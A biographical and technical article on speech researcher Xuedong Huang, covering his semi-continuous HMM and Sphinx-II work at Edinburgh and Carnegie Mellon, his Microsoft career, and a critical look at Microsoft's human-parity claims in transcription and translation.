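# Xuedong Huang: speech researcher, Microsoft AI leader and Zoom's chief technology officer

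## Who is Xuedong Huang, and what is he known for?

Xuedong Huang (黄学东, born 1962), who also goes by X.D., is a Chinese-American computer scientist and the chief technology officer of Zoom, the video-meeting company. He is known for his work on speech recognition, which turns spoken words into text. As a young researcher at Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon, he improved the statistical models that speech recognisers then used, and he directed the research behind one recogniser, Sphinx-II. In 1993 he moved to Microsoft to start its speech group, and stayed for thirty years. There he contributed to three results that the IEEE Signal Processing Society's *Industry Leaders in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (2021) lists as milestones: "human parity" in transcribing conversation (2016), in machine translation (2018) and in captioning images (2020). Human parity is Microsoft's term for matching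 people's measured score on one particular test set.

### Education and career

The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' member profile, *Xuedong Huang*, and Zoom's *Our Team* give the same degree dates. The Computer History Museum's *Xuedong Huang* adds that his doctorate was in electrical engineering.

| Years | Place | Position or degree |
|---|---|---|
| to 1982 | Hunan University | Bachelor's degree |
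| 1982–1987 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | Master's degree (1984), then research |
| 1987–1989 | University of Edinburgh | PhD (1989) |
| 1989–1993 | Carnegie Mellon University, Pittsburgh | Postdoctoral researcher, then faculty member from 1990 |
| 1993–2023 | Microsoft | Founder of the speech group; later Technical Fellow and chief technology officer of Azure AI |
| since June 2023 | Zoom | Chief technology officer |

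Huang told ACM (2017), the Association for Computing Machinery, that he left Tsinghua in 1987 to "finish" his PhD research at Edinburgh. This suggests that he began his doctoral work in Beijing, during the three years after his master's degree. Two scholarships paid for his studies at Edinburgh, one from the university and one from a British scheme for overseas research students. Tsinghua University's *Alumni Awards* lists him in the class of 1982 for his master's in computer science, presumably the year he entered, since he received the degree in 1984.

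Sources differ slightly on when Huang joined the Carnegie Mellon faculty. He joined in 1989 according to the VinFuture Prize, a Vietnamese science award, but according to the American Academy he was first a postdoctoral researcher there and joined the faculty in 1990. The Academy's account is more detailed, and both fit an arrival in 1989.

Huang held several posts during his thirty years at Microsoft. He became general manager of the Speech Platforms Group in 2000, according to the Saras Institute's *History of Speech and Language Technology*, and around 2005 he was general manager for "Incubation" at Microsoft Research. In 2017 ACM introduced him as a Technical Fellow (a senior rank for engineers) and the company's Chief Speech Scientist. The title of chief technology officer of Azure AI appears in the signal processing society's 2021 interview, and he still held it in February 2023. Short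 biographies also tend to run these posts together, as if he had been Technical Fellow and chief technology officer of Azure AI for all thirty years, but Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, only opened in 2010.

Huang became Zoom's chief technology officer that June, when his predecessor, Brendan Ittelson, took another post in the company. Zoom still listed Huang in that role, in charge of its AI strategy and services, on a roster updated after April 2026.

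### Why speech

Huang traces his interest in speech to his time as a graduate student in AI at Tsinghua, when he wanted to enter Chinese text into a computer with a Western keyboard. Writing Chinese requires several thousand characters, so a typist using such a keyboard has to enter each one with a code for its sound or shape. Speaking to the computer would make the code unnecessary. He told ACM he came to see that speech mattered to the future of computing "beyond helping 1.2 billion Chinese".

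The first computer Huang used for speech recognition, in 1985, was an IBM PC XT desktop. It was too slow, so he and his colleagues added a Texas Instruments signal-processing chip to recognize speech in real time. Huang compares this to a modern PC, where an Nvidia graphics chip takes over heavy arithmetic from the main processor.

Huang gave these recollections three decades later, and his dates are a little loose. In the 2021 interview he says he has worked on spoken language "since 1982", the year he finished at Hunan, but in the same sentence he places this after his graduate studies, which ended in 1989. The 1985 machine is a more reliable guide to when he started. By 2021 he was also giving a broader reason for the work, telling the IEEE Signal Processing Society that many of the world's 7,000 languages will be gone by the end of the century and that speech and translation technology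 can help to preserve them.

Speaking removes the need for a keyboard, but many Chinese characters share a pronunciation. Even a machine that identifies a syllable perfectly has to use the neighbouring words to work out which character the speaker meant. English has the same problem on a smaller scale, with "two", "too" and "to". The speech recognisers of the 1980s and 1990s dealt with it by combining a model of sounds with a model of word sequences.

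### How a recogniser chooses its words

Call the recorded sound Y and a candidate string of words W. The recogniser wants the W that is most probable given Y. Nobody can tabulate that probability directly, but Bayes's rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, lets the recogniser compare candidates by a product of two things that engineers can estimate:

P(W | Y) is proportional to P(Y | W) × P(W)

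The first factor, P(Y | W), is how likely those words are to produce that sound, and it comes from the acoustic model. The second, P(W), is how likely anyone is to say those words, and it comes from the language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow which. A bigram model predicts each word from the previous word, and a trigram model uses the previous two.

Suppose a caller on a bad line says "call the bank". The acoustic model slightly prefers "call the bang", at 0.03 against 0.02. The language model gives "call the bank" a probability of 0.001 and "call the bang" 0.00001. The products are 0.00002 for "bank" and 0.0000003 for "bang", so the right word wins by a factor of nearly 70, although the sound alone pointed the other way. (These numbers are invented, and real ones are far smaller.)

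A result from Huang's time at Carnegie Mellon illustrates how much the second factor can matter. In *Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*, Huang, Alleva and colleagues (1990) tested an improved version of the university's Sphinx system, which could recognise speech from people whose voices were not in the training data. With a word-pair grammar, a crude language model that lists only which words may follow which and contains no information about sound, the system had an error rate of 4.3%. Without any grammar, the rate on the same test set was 19.9%, so the grammar removed more than three quarters of the errors.

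Most systems of the period used a hidden Markov model, or HMM, as the acoustic model. An HMM is a statistical model that treats speech as sounds produced by a sequence of unseen states, each with its own probabilities. The mathematics appeared in a 1966 paper by Leonard Baum and Ted Petrie. James Baker, who later wrote a history of the field with Huang, described a speech system called Dragon in a 1975 paper. *First-Hand:The Hidden Markov Model*, on the engineering history site ETHW, lists both papers in its references.

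About every hundredth of a second, the recogniser measures the sound's spectrum, which is how much energy it has at each frequency. In the model, the speaker is in some state at each of those moments, roughly the beginning, middle or end of a speech sound, and then either stays there or moves on to the next. Each state has its own probabilities for the possible measurements. The states are called "hidden" because the recogniser has only the measurements.

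Take a sound with two states, A and then B, and three measurements. The speaker starts in A and ends in B, which leaves two possible routes, A-A-B and A-B-B. Let the chance of staying in A be 0.6, of moving from A to B 0.4, and of staying in B 0.7. State A fits the first measurement with a probability of 0.5 and the second with 0.3. State B fits the second with 0.2 and the third with 0.4. Multiplying along each route gives:

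- A-A-B: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144
- A-B-B: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.0112

The sum, 0.0256, is the probability that this sound would produce those three measurements. The recogniser makes the same calculation for rival sounds, joins the sound models into words with a pronunciation dictionary, and joins the words into sentences, which yields P(Y | W). The scheme also copes with changes in tempo, because if someone drags out a vowel, the best route spends longer in that vowel's states.

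Training adjusts all these probabilities until they match a body of recorded speech. The "fit" probabilities are hard to estimate because a large system has many states and not enough recordings of each. Huang's research at Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon was largely about that shortage, and his semi-continuous HMM eased it by letting states share their statistics.

### How to count the errors

Claims about speech recognition nearly always rest on word error rate: the words a recogniser substitutes, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words actually spoken. Suppose someone says:

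*please call the bank on Main Street before noon today*

and the recogniser prints:

*please call a bank Main Street before the noon today*

It has substituted "a" for "the", dropped "on" and inserted a stray "the". That makes three errors against ten spoken words, a word error rate of 30%, though most readers would still understand when to be at the bank. The measure counts a wrong article and a wrong surname as equally bad, and because it also counts insertions, a very poor transcript can score above 100%. The rate also depends on the test set, and the same system will do much worse on a noisy meeting than on someone reading aloud.

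Researchers usually report progress in speech recognition as a relative reduction in error rate. A fall from 10% to 8% is a relative reduction of 20%, but only two fewer errors per hundred words. Huang told ACM in 2017 that the field had achieved relative reductions of around 15–20% a year, and he expected this to continue for some years. He cited Switchboard, a test made of recorded telephone conversations, on which Microsoft had reached 5.8% and IBM 5.5% about six months later. That is a relative reduction of about 5% in half a year, or 10% a year if it continued, which is below the rate he gave, though a single six-month gap isn't much evidence either way.

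### Honours

Huang's earliest prizes were for research, including Carnegie Mellon's Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence in 1992. The medal is named after the AI pioneer who founded the university's computer science school. Each year, Carnegie Mellon gives it to a person or group from the university whose work fits Newell's maxim that good science answers real problems, gets the details right and makes a difference (Steinberg, 2004, *Reid Simmons Wins Allen Newell Medal for Research Excellence*). The ACM/AAAI Allen Newell Award is a separate honour for a whole career, and LSU's *ACM/AAAI Allen Newell Award* lists winners from 1994.

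In 1993 Huang received a best paper award in speech processing from the IEEE, the international engineers' institute. The IEEE's signal processing society now gives up to six best paper awards a year, judging papers on quality, originality, subject matter and timeliness, though the 1993 rules may have differed. In 2000 Huang became an IEEE Fellow, a grade that the IEEE Communications Society's *IEEE Fellows Elevated as of 1 January 2000* describes as recognition of "technical, educational, and leadership achievements".

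Huang became an ACM Fellow in 2016 "for contributions to spoken language processing". ACM (2016) named 53 new Fellows on 8 December 2016, and the list in Communications of the ACM includes him. ACM reported in July 2017 that the banquet for the new Fellows took place on 24 June, which is why some biographies date his fellowship to 2017. Fellows are chosen by their peers, and ACM describes them as the top one percent of its members.

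The Amar G. Bose Industrial Leader Award is also variously dated 2022 and 2023. It is one of the IEEE Signal Processing Society's 2022 awards, which the society presented at its 2023 conference. The citation reads "for contributions to speech recognition and industrial leadership in artificial intelligence". The second half matters more, because the society gives this award for executive leadership that opens up new uses of signal processing in business. It gives a separate prize, the Industrial Innovation Award, for technical contributions by people working in industry.

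Two academies elected Huang in 2023. The National Academy of Engineering (2023) named him among 106 new American members on 7 February, and it counts election among the highest distinctions an engineer can receive. It chose him for "technical contributions and leadership in speech and language technologies and products", and singled out his part in developing "cloud-based intelligent systems". The announcement lists him in a job at Microsoft, which he had left by the induction ceremony in October.

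The American Academy of Arts and Sciences elected Xuedong Huang in computer sciences, within its mathematical and physical sciences class. Northwestern Engineering's *Huang Elected to American Academy of Arts and Sciences* (2020), which is about an unrelated engineer, Yonggang Huang, describes the academy as one of the country's oldest honorary societies, with artists and public leaders among its members as well as scientists.

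His most recent honour, a 2026 Ellis Island Medal of Honor, has little to do with speech. Black Tie International Magazine's *Ellis Island Medals of Honor* lists him among the medallists, and the Ellis Island Honors Society's *2026 Ellis Island Medals of Honor* (2026) puts their number at 76, with the ceremony on 16 May. The society celebrates Americans of immigrant descent, and others of distinguished character, for their contributions in fields from business to the arts. The criteria for the next round of nominations include professional awards, but also humanitarian work and how nominees honour their ethnic heritage.

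## What did he contribute at Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon?

Huang's main technical idea from these years was the semi-continuous hidden Markov model, which he developed with Mervyn Jack at Edinburgh and then took to Carnegie Mellon. His other major project there, Sphinx-II, made the fewest errors on read newspaper text in a US government evaluation in November 1992. Colleagues contributed much of Sphinx-II's accuracy, especially Mei-Yuh Hwang, a doctoral student he co-supervised, who developed its senones.

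### The semi-continuous model

In the late 1980s engineers had two main ways of describing the sounds in a state. One, the discrete HMM, uses a codebook, a list of typical sounds with perhaps 256 entries. The recogniser replaces each slice of speech with the nearest entry, and each state has a table of how often each entry occurs in it. Given enough recordings, the table can represent any pattern, but the replacement loses information. Two nearly identical slices can be replaced with different entries.

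A continuous HMM replaces the codebook with separate Gaussians, or bell curves, for each state, which describe the measurements directly. This avoids the rounding but requires many numbers. With 12 measurements per slice, a simple Gaussian needs 12 means and 12 variances, so a state with 256 Gaussians needs 6,144 numbers, plus 256 weights. A thousand such states would need 6.4 million. Engineers could use fewer Gaussians per state, but a handful cannot represent the variety in people's voices.

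Huang and Jack combined the two in *Hidden Markov modelling of speech based on a semicontinuous model* (1988). They kept the codebook but turned each entry into a Gaussian, so that neighbouring entries overlap. All states share these Gaussians and differ only in how they weight them. In the example above, the system would need the 6,144 numbers only once, plus 256 weights for each state, or about 262,000 numbers in all.

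The formula is:

b_s(x) = Σ_j f(x | O_j) × b_s(O_j)

- x is the set of measurements for one slice of sound.
- s is the state.
- O_j is entry j in the codebook, and the sum runs over all the entries.
- f(x | O_j) is the height of entry j's bell curve at x, which is the same for every state.
- b_s(O_j) is the weight of entry j in state s, which corresponds to the probability in a discrete HMM's table. Each state's weights add up to 1.
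- b_s(x) is the resulting density, a measure of how well state s fits x.

A codebook for a single measurement of the sound might have two entries, whose bell curves have means of 0 and 2 and a variance of 1, and one state might give them weights of 0.1 and 0.9. If the measurement rises from 0.9 to 1.1, it crosses the border between the entries at 1, so a discrete HMM switches from the first entry to the second and its output jumps from 0.1 to 0.9. In the semi-continuous model, the two curves have heights of 0.266 and 0.218 at 0.9, so the output is 0.1 × 0.266 + 0.9 × 0.218, or about 0.22. At 1.1 the two heights are swapped, and the output rises only to about 0.26.

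The overlap also helps in training. A discrete HMM would count a measurement of 0.9 entirely towards the first entry. The semi-continuous model divides it in proportion to the two terms of the sum, about 12% to the first entry and 88% to the second. Each recording helps to estimate several weights at once, so the model needs less data. Training also adjusts the bell curves, so the codebook and the HMM improve together.

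Huang and Jack's paper appeared in January 1988, within about a year of Huang's leaving Beijing. They tested the model on spoken digits, and it outperformed both a discrete HMM and dynamic time warping, an older method that stretches stored examples of words to match the input.

Jerome Bellegarda and David Nahamoo of IBM were working on a similar approach and presented "tied mixture" models at a conference in Glasgow in 1989. Huang and his co-authors cited that work the same year among the experiments in which the semi-continuous model had improved accuracy, so they evidently regarded it as the same idea. The technique has two names because two groups developed it, though Huang and Jack published first.

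### How much did it help?

At Carnegie Mellon, Huang tried the model on a much harder task with Hsiao-Wuen Hon and Kai-Fu Lee, who had built the original Sphinx for his doctorate using discrete HMMs. Huang, Hon and Lee's 1989 paper, *Large-Vocabulary Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition with Semi-Continuous Hidden Markov Models*, compared the three kinds of HMM on a 991-word vocabulary, with 4,358 training sentences from 105 speakers and 300 test sentences from another 12. The three researchers used two versions of the sound measurements, one with the frequency scale warped to resemble human hearing and one without the warping.

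| Model | Word accuracy, warped scale | Word accuracy, plain scale |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 88.0% | 83.8% |
| Continuous, four Gaussians per state | 81.3% | no result given |
| Semi-continuous, best-matching entry only | 84.0% | 85.5% |
| Semi-continuous, four best-matching entries | 89.1% | 88.5% |

In the paper's main result, the semi-continuous model made over 29% fewer errors than the discrete one and 41% fewer than the continuous one. The 29% comes from the plain scale, where accuracy rose from 83.8% to a best of 88.6% with six entries, and the 41% comes from the warped scale. Both comparisons somewhat favor the new model. Discrete HMMs did much better on the warped scale, where the semi-continuous model reduced errors by less than 10%. The continuous model had only four Gaussians per state, and these assumed that the measurements were uncorrelated, although the warping made them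 correlated.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged most of this, including the correlation problem and the fact that the discrete model on the warped scale was about as accurate as theirs on the plain one. They had also used a cut-down Sphinx with 200 models of sounds in context. The standard version had 1,000 and already reached 91% accuracy with discrete HMMs, so the 1989 test did not show whether the new model would improve the best available system.

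In their 1990 work on the full Sphinx, Huang and colleagues found that semi-continuous models modestly reduced the error rate, from 6.9% to 6.0%, a relative reduction of 13%. Because these models needed less training data, the team could also train separate models for men and women. Data had been especially short for women, who supplied only a third of the training speech. With a richer set of measurements, switching from discrete HMMs to separate semi-continuous models for men and women reduced the error rate from 5.7% to 4.7%.

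### Senones

The semi-continuous model shares bell curves between states, but each state still needs its own weights. There were far too many states because a speech sound changes with its neighbours. Hwang's doctoral thesis, *Subphonetic Acoustic Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition* (1993), gives the example of T, which is close to "ch" in "trip" and to D in "stop". Recognisers therefore used triphones, separate models of a sound for each pair of neighbours. English has about 50 sounds, so there are around 125,000 possible triphones, and no collection of recordings covers them all.

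Lee's solution in the original Sphinx was to merge similar triphones. But two triphones may begin alike and end differently, and a merged model averages endings that should stay separate. Hwang instead grouped similar states from different triphones, with all the states in a group sharing one set of weights. She called such a group a senone. On the 1,000-word task, this reduced errors by 19% compared with merging whole triphones.

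Some triphones in the test speech never occur in the training recordings. For these, earlier systems used a cruder model that ignored one or both neighbouring sounds. Hwang instead used decision trees, which sort states by yes-or-no questions about the neighbouring sounds. In "welcome", for example, the K has an L before it and a weak vowel after it. The first question is whether the preceding sound is a nasal or another resonant sound, and the answer is yes because L is resonant. Further questions lead to one of six senones for the beginning of a K, even if that combination never occurred in training. A program built the trees by choosing among questions that experts had supplied. Modelling unseen triphones this way reduced errors by a further 10% on newspaper text with a 5,000-word vocabulary.

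The name "senone" comes from "fenones", small sound units that IBM had introduced in 1987. Hwang's thesis also describes related work at Dragon Systems in the United States, GEC-Marconi in Britain and the ATR laboratories in Japan. On her professional web page, *Mei-Yuh Hwang*, she writes that she coined "senone" in 1992 and was the first to propose clustering states with decision trees for continuous speech.

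Senones lasted longer than the shared codebook. Hwang's thesis already loosened the codebook by giving eight classes of sound their own Gaussians. When neural networks replaced Gaussians after 2010, engineers typically trained them to recognise shared HMM states. Huang, Baker and Reddy (2014), in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition*, describe this technique as inherited directly from earlier systems. Hwang dates the technique's decline to the recent arrival of networks that convert sound directly to text.

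### What went into Sphinx-II

Sphinx-II combined these two kinds of sharing with new measurements, a new search procedure and a better language model. It had four codebooks of 256 entries each: one for the shape of the spectrum, two for how that shape changed over time, and one for loudness and its changes. The measurements have to include any information about change because an HMM treats each slice as independent of the slices before it.

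The search is difficult because a recogniser cannot score every possible sentence. Many systems made a quick first pass with crude models and then rescored the best candidates, but if the first pass dropped the right sentence, nothing later could bring it back. Sphinx-II used detailed sound models from the start, in three passes:

1. The first pass went through the recording from left to right with a bigram language model and noted where each plausible word might end.
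2. The second went from right to left and noted where each word might begin.
3. The third built complete sentences from these words. It always extended the partial sentence with the best total of two scores, one for the words so far and one for the best possible continuation, which it could look up from the earlier passes.

The result was a ranked list of sentences, which a trigram model then reordered. A backward model, which predicted each word from the two after it, worked best, though an ordinary forward model was nearly as good.

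The team also changed how the recogniser balanced acoustic and language probabilities. Because both are rough estimates, engineers give the language model an extra weight, which they tune by trial and error. Sphinx-II's "unified stochastic engine" instead learned different weights for different words from the recogniser's mistakes.

Huang, Alleva and colleagues, in *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System*, credited the parts with these reductions in errors:

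| Part | Fewer errors | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| New measurements in four codebooks | over 25% | original Sphinx |
| Semi-continuous models | over 20% | discrete HMMs |
| Separate models for men and women | 10% | one set of models |
| Senones | 35% | original Sphinx |
| Unified stochastic engine (early test) | 5% | separate tuning |
| Trigram reordering | 22% | bigram search alone |

Huang and his colleagues reported that their system's error rate on the 5,000-word newspaper task fell from 20% to 5% in one year. They gave no single percentage for the three-pass search's share of that improvement.

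Applied one after another, the six reductions would take the error rate from 20% to about 5%, but this is a misleading account of that year. *Applying SPHINX-II to the DARPA Wall Street Journal CSR Task*, by Alleva, Hon and colleagues, reported a starting error rate of 19.5% in a February 1992 trial. The system already had four codebooks, semi-continuous models for each sex and 6,255 senones shared by 16,713 triphones. The improvement after February must have come from later additions, such as the decision trees, revised measurements, the three-pass search and the trigram model.

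Most of the February work went into getting the system to run at all on a vocabulary several times larger than before. Taking account of the last sound of the previous word reduced errors from 24.7% to 19.5%. Changes to the search program cut its memory use from 172 to 57 megabytes and its running time from 167 to about 40 times the length of the speech.

### The November 1992 evaluation

*Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program*, the official report by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, shows that Carnegie Mellon had the lowest error rates in the tests of read newspaper text that it entered in 1992. These tests were part of an evaluation held by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and used speakers the systems had not been trained on. Carnegie Mellon's closest rival was BBN, a research company in Massachusetts. Short biographies of Huang often make the broader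 claim that Sphinx-II was the best system in every category of the evaluation, which the report does not support.

| Test | Carnegie Mellon | BBN |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper text, 5,000 words, bigram | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Newspaper text, 5,000 words, trigram | 5.3% | 7.3% |
| Newspaper text, 20,000 words, bigram | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Newspaper text, 20,000 words, trigram | 12.8% | 14.8% |
| Spontaneous questions about air travel | 4.7% | 4.3% |
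| Spontaneous dictation of news | did not enter | 24.9% |

Six groups took the 5,000-word bigram test, and the other four had error rates between 9.7% and 15.0%. Carnegie Mellon's lead over every rival passed all four of the report's tests of statistical significance. At 20,000 words, its bigram lead over BBN passed only one of the four. The evidence for BBN's lead on the travel questions was just as weak.

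The newspaper tests had 16 parts, and no group entered all of them. Carnegie Mellon did not enter the tests for systems trained on a particular speaker or the tests of spontaneous dictation. In the February trial, its error rate on spontaneous dictation had been between 45% and 56%. It entered a test with other microphones, where its best version had an error rate of 17.7%, compared with 27.3% for SRI International, the only other entrant.

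Carnegie Mellon also did best at understanding the travel questions. When the systems worked from typed transcripts, with no speech recognition involved, its weighted error score was 12.3%, against 18.4% for MIT, the next best. Pallett and colleagues attribute the system to Ward and Issar, neither of whom co-wrote the Sphinx-II overview.

Huang and his Sphinx-II colleagues concluded that there was still "a large gap between commercial applications and laboratory systems". The 5% error rate was for people reading aloud into a good microphone, with a vocabulary that covered every word. With a 20,000-word vocabulary, more than a quarter of the test sentences contained a word the system did not have, and even without those sentences the error rate was above 9%. Adding over 20,000 training recordings and a correction for noise only reduced the overall rate from 12.8% to 12.4%. That system had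 an error rate of 18.0% on a "stress test" that included spontaneous speech and unfamiliar microphones.

### Who did what

The Saras Institute credits Huang with directing the development of Sphinx-II, and he is the first author of both overviews of the system. Raj Reddy led the wider speech group and was Hwang's main adviser. Huang told ACM he was a junior research faculty member at the time, and he shared the credit for semi-continuous models with colleagues at Edinburgh and Carnegie Mellon.

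Hwang's thesis is the best guide to who did the rest of the work. The senones were her doctoral research, which began in 1990, and Huang advised her closely in its last two years. Fil Alleva wrote the decoder, the program that carries out the search, and she doubted that she could have finished her experiments as quickly without it. She also thanks Hon for research ideas and Robert Weide for help with linguistics. They all started from Lee's original Sphinx, and Lee and Hon both co-wrote the journal account, *The SPHINX-II speech recognition system* (Huang, Alleva and colleagues, 1993). Ronald Rosenfeld, another of its six co-authors, worked on language modelling, but neither Hwang's thesis nor the shorter overview specifies what he did for the trigram part. Hwang lists the 1992 Allen Newell medal among her own awards too, which suggests that the university gave it to several members of the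 team.

In *Senones, multi-pass search, and unified stochastic modeling in sphinx-II*, Hwang, Alleva and Huang (1993) named the three techniques in the title as what set the system apart, and mentioned semi-continuous models only as its foundation. By then other laboratories also had tied-mixture systems, so Huang's idea from Edinburgh no longer gave Sphinx-II an advantage, though the senones and the search did. Hwang and Alleva also joined Microsoft. *From CMU Sphinx-II to Microsoft Whisper*, by Alleva, Beeferman and colleagues there, described the recogniser that followed.

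## What did he build in thirty years at Microsoft?

Huang's work at Microsoft began with a speech recogniser for ordinary PCs and ended with a range of cloud AI services. He told ACM that Microsoft persuaded him to leave Carnegie Mellon by arguing that at Microsoft he could bring speech recognition to the mass market. He flew from Pittsburgh to Seattle on 1 January 1993. His new group started by licensing Carnegie Mellon's technology, he recalled on a Microsoft Research podcast (2019).

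### Making Sphinx-II fit a home PC

Sphinx-II was far too large and slow for a home computer. Huang's group wanted to run speech recognition on a PC with a 486 processor, four megabytes of memory, a standard sound card and a desktop microphone. Huang, Acero and colleagues described the result in a 1995 paper, *Microsoft Windows Highly Intelligent Speech Recognizer*. They called the system Whisper, an abbreviation of that title. It is unrelated to OpenAI's later speech model of the same name.

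Whisper used about a twentieth of Sphinx-II's memory and ran five times faster. On a task with 260 spoken commands, it had a word error rate of 1.4% and needed only 800 kilobytes. The task was much easier than the newspaper tests of 1992 because the speaker could say only a limited set of things.

Part of the saving came from run-length compression, which stores a repeated value once with the number of repeats. This suits the sound model because most of the typical sounds in the codebook hardly ever occur in a given senone, so the table of weights repeats the same tiny number many times. For example, eight neighbouring entries of 0.28, 0.02 and then six of 0.001 are stored as 0.28, 0.02 and "0.001, six times". The recogniser can also do its arithmetic once for each run.

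Whisper also saved time in the search. A recogniser follows many partial sentences at once and drops, or prunes, those whose scores fall too far behind the best. Under a rule the team called "rich get richer", Whisper varied the effort it spent on each candidate. Promising candidates got a lenient cut-off and the detailed sound models, while weaker ones got a stricter cut-off and simpler models that ignored the neighbouring sounds. This can drop a correct sentence that scores poorly at the start, but a small set of commands contains few similar alternatives to confuse it with.

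### From Windows to the cloud

Whisper reached the public through SAPI, the Speech Application Programming Interface, which Microsoft introduced with Windows 95. SAPI gave programmers a standard way to use a speech recogniser without building their own. Huang calls it the industry's first speech interface of this kind. Microsoft's *Whisper* page lists later products with the recogniser, including the Encarta encyclopedia, Windows 2000, Office XP and Windows XP. His group also worked on speech synthesis, under the name Whistler, and on language understanding, under the name Leap.

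Huang eventually moved from research to a product group and took his team with him. As general manager, he oversaw Speech Server, which companies could use to build automated telephone services. After it shipped in 2004, he stopped working on speech for about a decade. He ran new projects for the research division and was an architect at Bing, the search engine, when Satya Nadella, later Microsoft's chief executive, led it.

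He then helped to start several AI projects, including Project Philly, a large cluster of graphics chips, and CNTK, a toolkit for building and training neural networks. CNTK's main advantage was its speed when training on many machines. When several machines train one network, each calculates corrections to the network's weights and must keep exchanging them with the others. CNTK could shrink each correction to a single bit, which cut the traffic 32-fold, and it carried the rounding error over to the next exchange.

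As an invented example, let the bit stand for either +0.5 or −0.5, and let three successive corrections be 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2:

1. The machine sends +0.5 for the first, which is 0.2 too much.
2. It subtracts that excess from the second correction, leaving −0.1, and sends −0.5. This is 0.4 too little.
3. It adds the shortfall to the third, making 0.6, and sends +0.5.

Although each message was crude, the machine has sent a total of 0.5, close to the true total of 0.6. With this method and less frequent exchanges, Microsoft's speech researchers cut training on 2,000 hours of recordings from months to between one and three weeks.

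By late 2015 Huang was chief speech scientist, according to Microsoft's *Speak, hear, talk*. That year Microsoft launched Project Oxford, a set of AI services that ran on the company's servers. Developers could send a recording over the internet and get text back, whereas SAPI had relied on the user's PC. One planned service would let developers adapt the recogniser to noisy places or unusual speakers. Project Oxford grew into Azure Cognitive Services, which added translation and computer vision. By 2021 its customers included the European Parliament, which was working with Microsoft on translating speech live into its 24 official languages.

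Huang took charge of a combined speech and language group around 2016. He was still a "distinguished engineer" in November 2016 but had become a Technical Fellow by July 2017. By March 2018 he also ran Microsoft's work on machine translation, and by 2021 he was chief technology officer of Azure AI.

### The four human parity results

Between 2016 and 2020, Microsoft announced that its systems had matched people on four kinds of task. Higher scores are better in every row except the first, which counts errors.

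| Year | Task | Test set | People | System |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Transcribing telephone calls | Switchboard | 5.9% | 5.8% |
| 2018 | Translating Chinese news into English | newstest2017 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| 2019 | Answering a series of questions about a text | CoQA | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| 2020 | Captioning images | nocaps | 85.3 | 86.6 |

All four margins are small, so a great deal depends on how the researchers measured the people.

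### Telephone conversations

Researchers had long put the human error rate on conversational speech at 4%, but the figure came from a "personal communication" that nobody could trace. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues measured the rate themselves in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016). Microsoft already sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team added the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed each passage and a second corrected it. The transcribers' error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and 11.3% on CallHome, in which friends and relatives chat.

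Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%. It combined ten neural networks, six for sound and four for language, as Huang explained in Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans*. The sound networks still identified senones, from a set of 9,000 or 27,000, and a model of short word sequences then produced a list of candidate sentences. Reordering the list with neural language models, which can consider all the earlier words in a sentence, cut the error rate on Switchboard from 7.3% to 5.8%.

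The human transcribers and the machine made similar mistakes, mostly on short words such as "and" and "it". The main difference was that the machine often confused "uh", which signals that the speaker wants to continue, with "uh-huh", which encourages the other person to continue. The transcribers rarely did this. Their most common mistake was leaving out the word "I".

IBM's researchers doubted the human error rate and commissioned their own measurement. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three people transcribe the same calls, listening three or four times, and a fourth person check each transcript.

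| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1%, 5.2%, 5.6% | 6.8%, 7.6%, 7.8% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's 2016 system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's 2017 system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

All three of IBM's transcribers beat Microsoft's system on both tests. They won easily on CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers had left out far more words than IBM's had. Saon and colleagues also found that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training recordings, so the systems had already learned from most of the test voices.

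Microsoft responded with a better system that August. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, reported an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to IBM's best transcriber. They had enlarged the vocabulary from 30,500 words to 165,000 and added a language model that used the whole conversation so far, though in a simpler version of the system this model by itself reduced the error rate only from 6.8% to 6.7%. They argued that human accuracy is a range that depends on effort. That is fair because IBM's transcribers had worked more carefully than people usually do and had heard each remark in context. But the Microsoft team tested only on Switchboard in this paper, so it did not answer IBM's stronger objection about CallHome.

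Huang announced the 5.1% result in a Microsoft post that named several unsolved problems, including distant microphones, noise and accents. He was less careful in 2019, when he said that the 2017 system had outperformed "all four teams combined together". IBM had employed four individuals rather than teams, and Microsoft's system had tied with the best of the three transcripts.

Huang's main role in this work was to lead it. He set the challenge and co-authored both papers, but they list most authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much he contributed. Geoffrey Zweig managed the research group. According to Microsoft's announcement, the system reached parity at about 3:30 one morning in 2016 while Huang was asleep, and he learned of it from a colleague's post when he woke up.

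### Chinese news

*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's ratings of human and machine translations. Bilingual raters saw one Chinese sentence and one English version at a time, and scored from 0 to 100 how well the English conveyed the meaning. The best system averaged 69.0 and a new professional translation 68.5, a statistical tie.

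The result also depended on which human translation was used for comparison. The test set's original translation contained errors and scored only 62.1, which would have been easy to beat, so the researchers commissioned a new one as a harder target. Microsoft's public translation service scored 56.0 in the same test, so its customers were not yet getting anything close to human parity.

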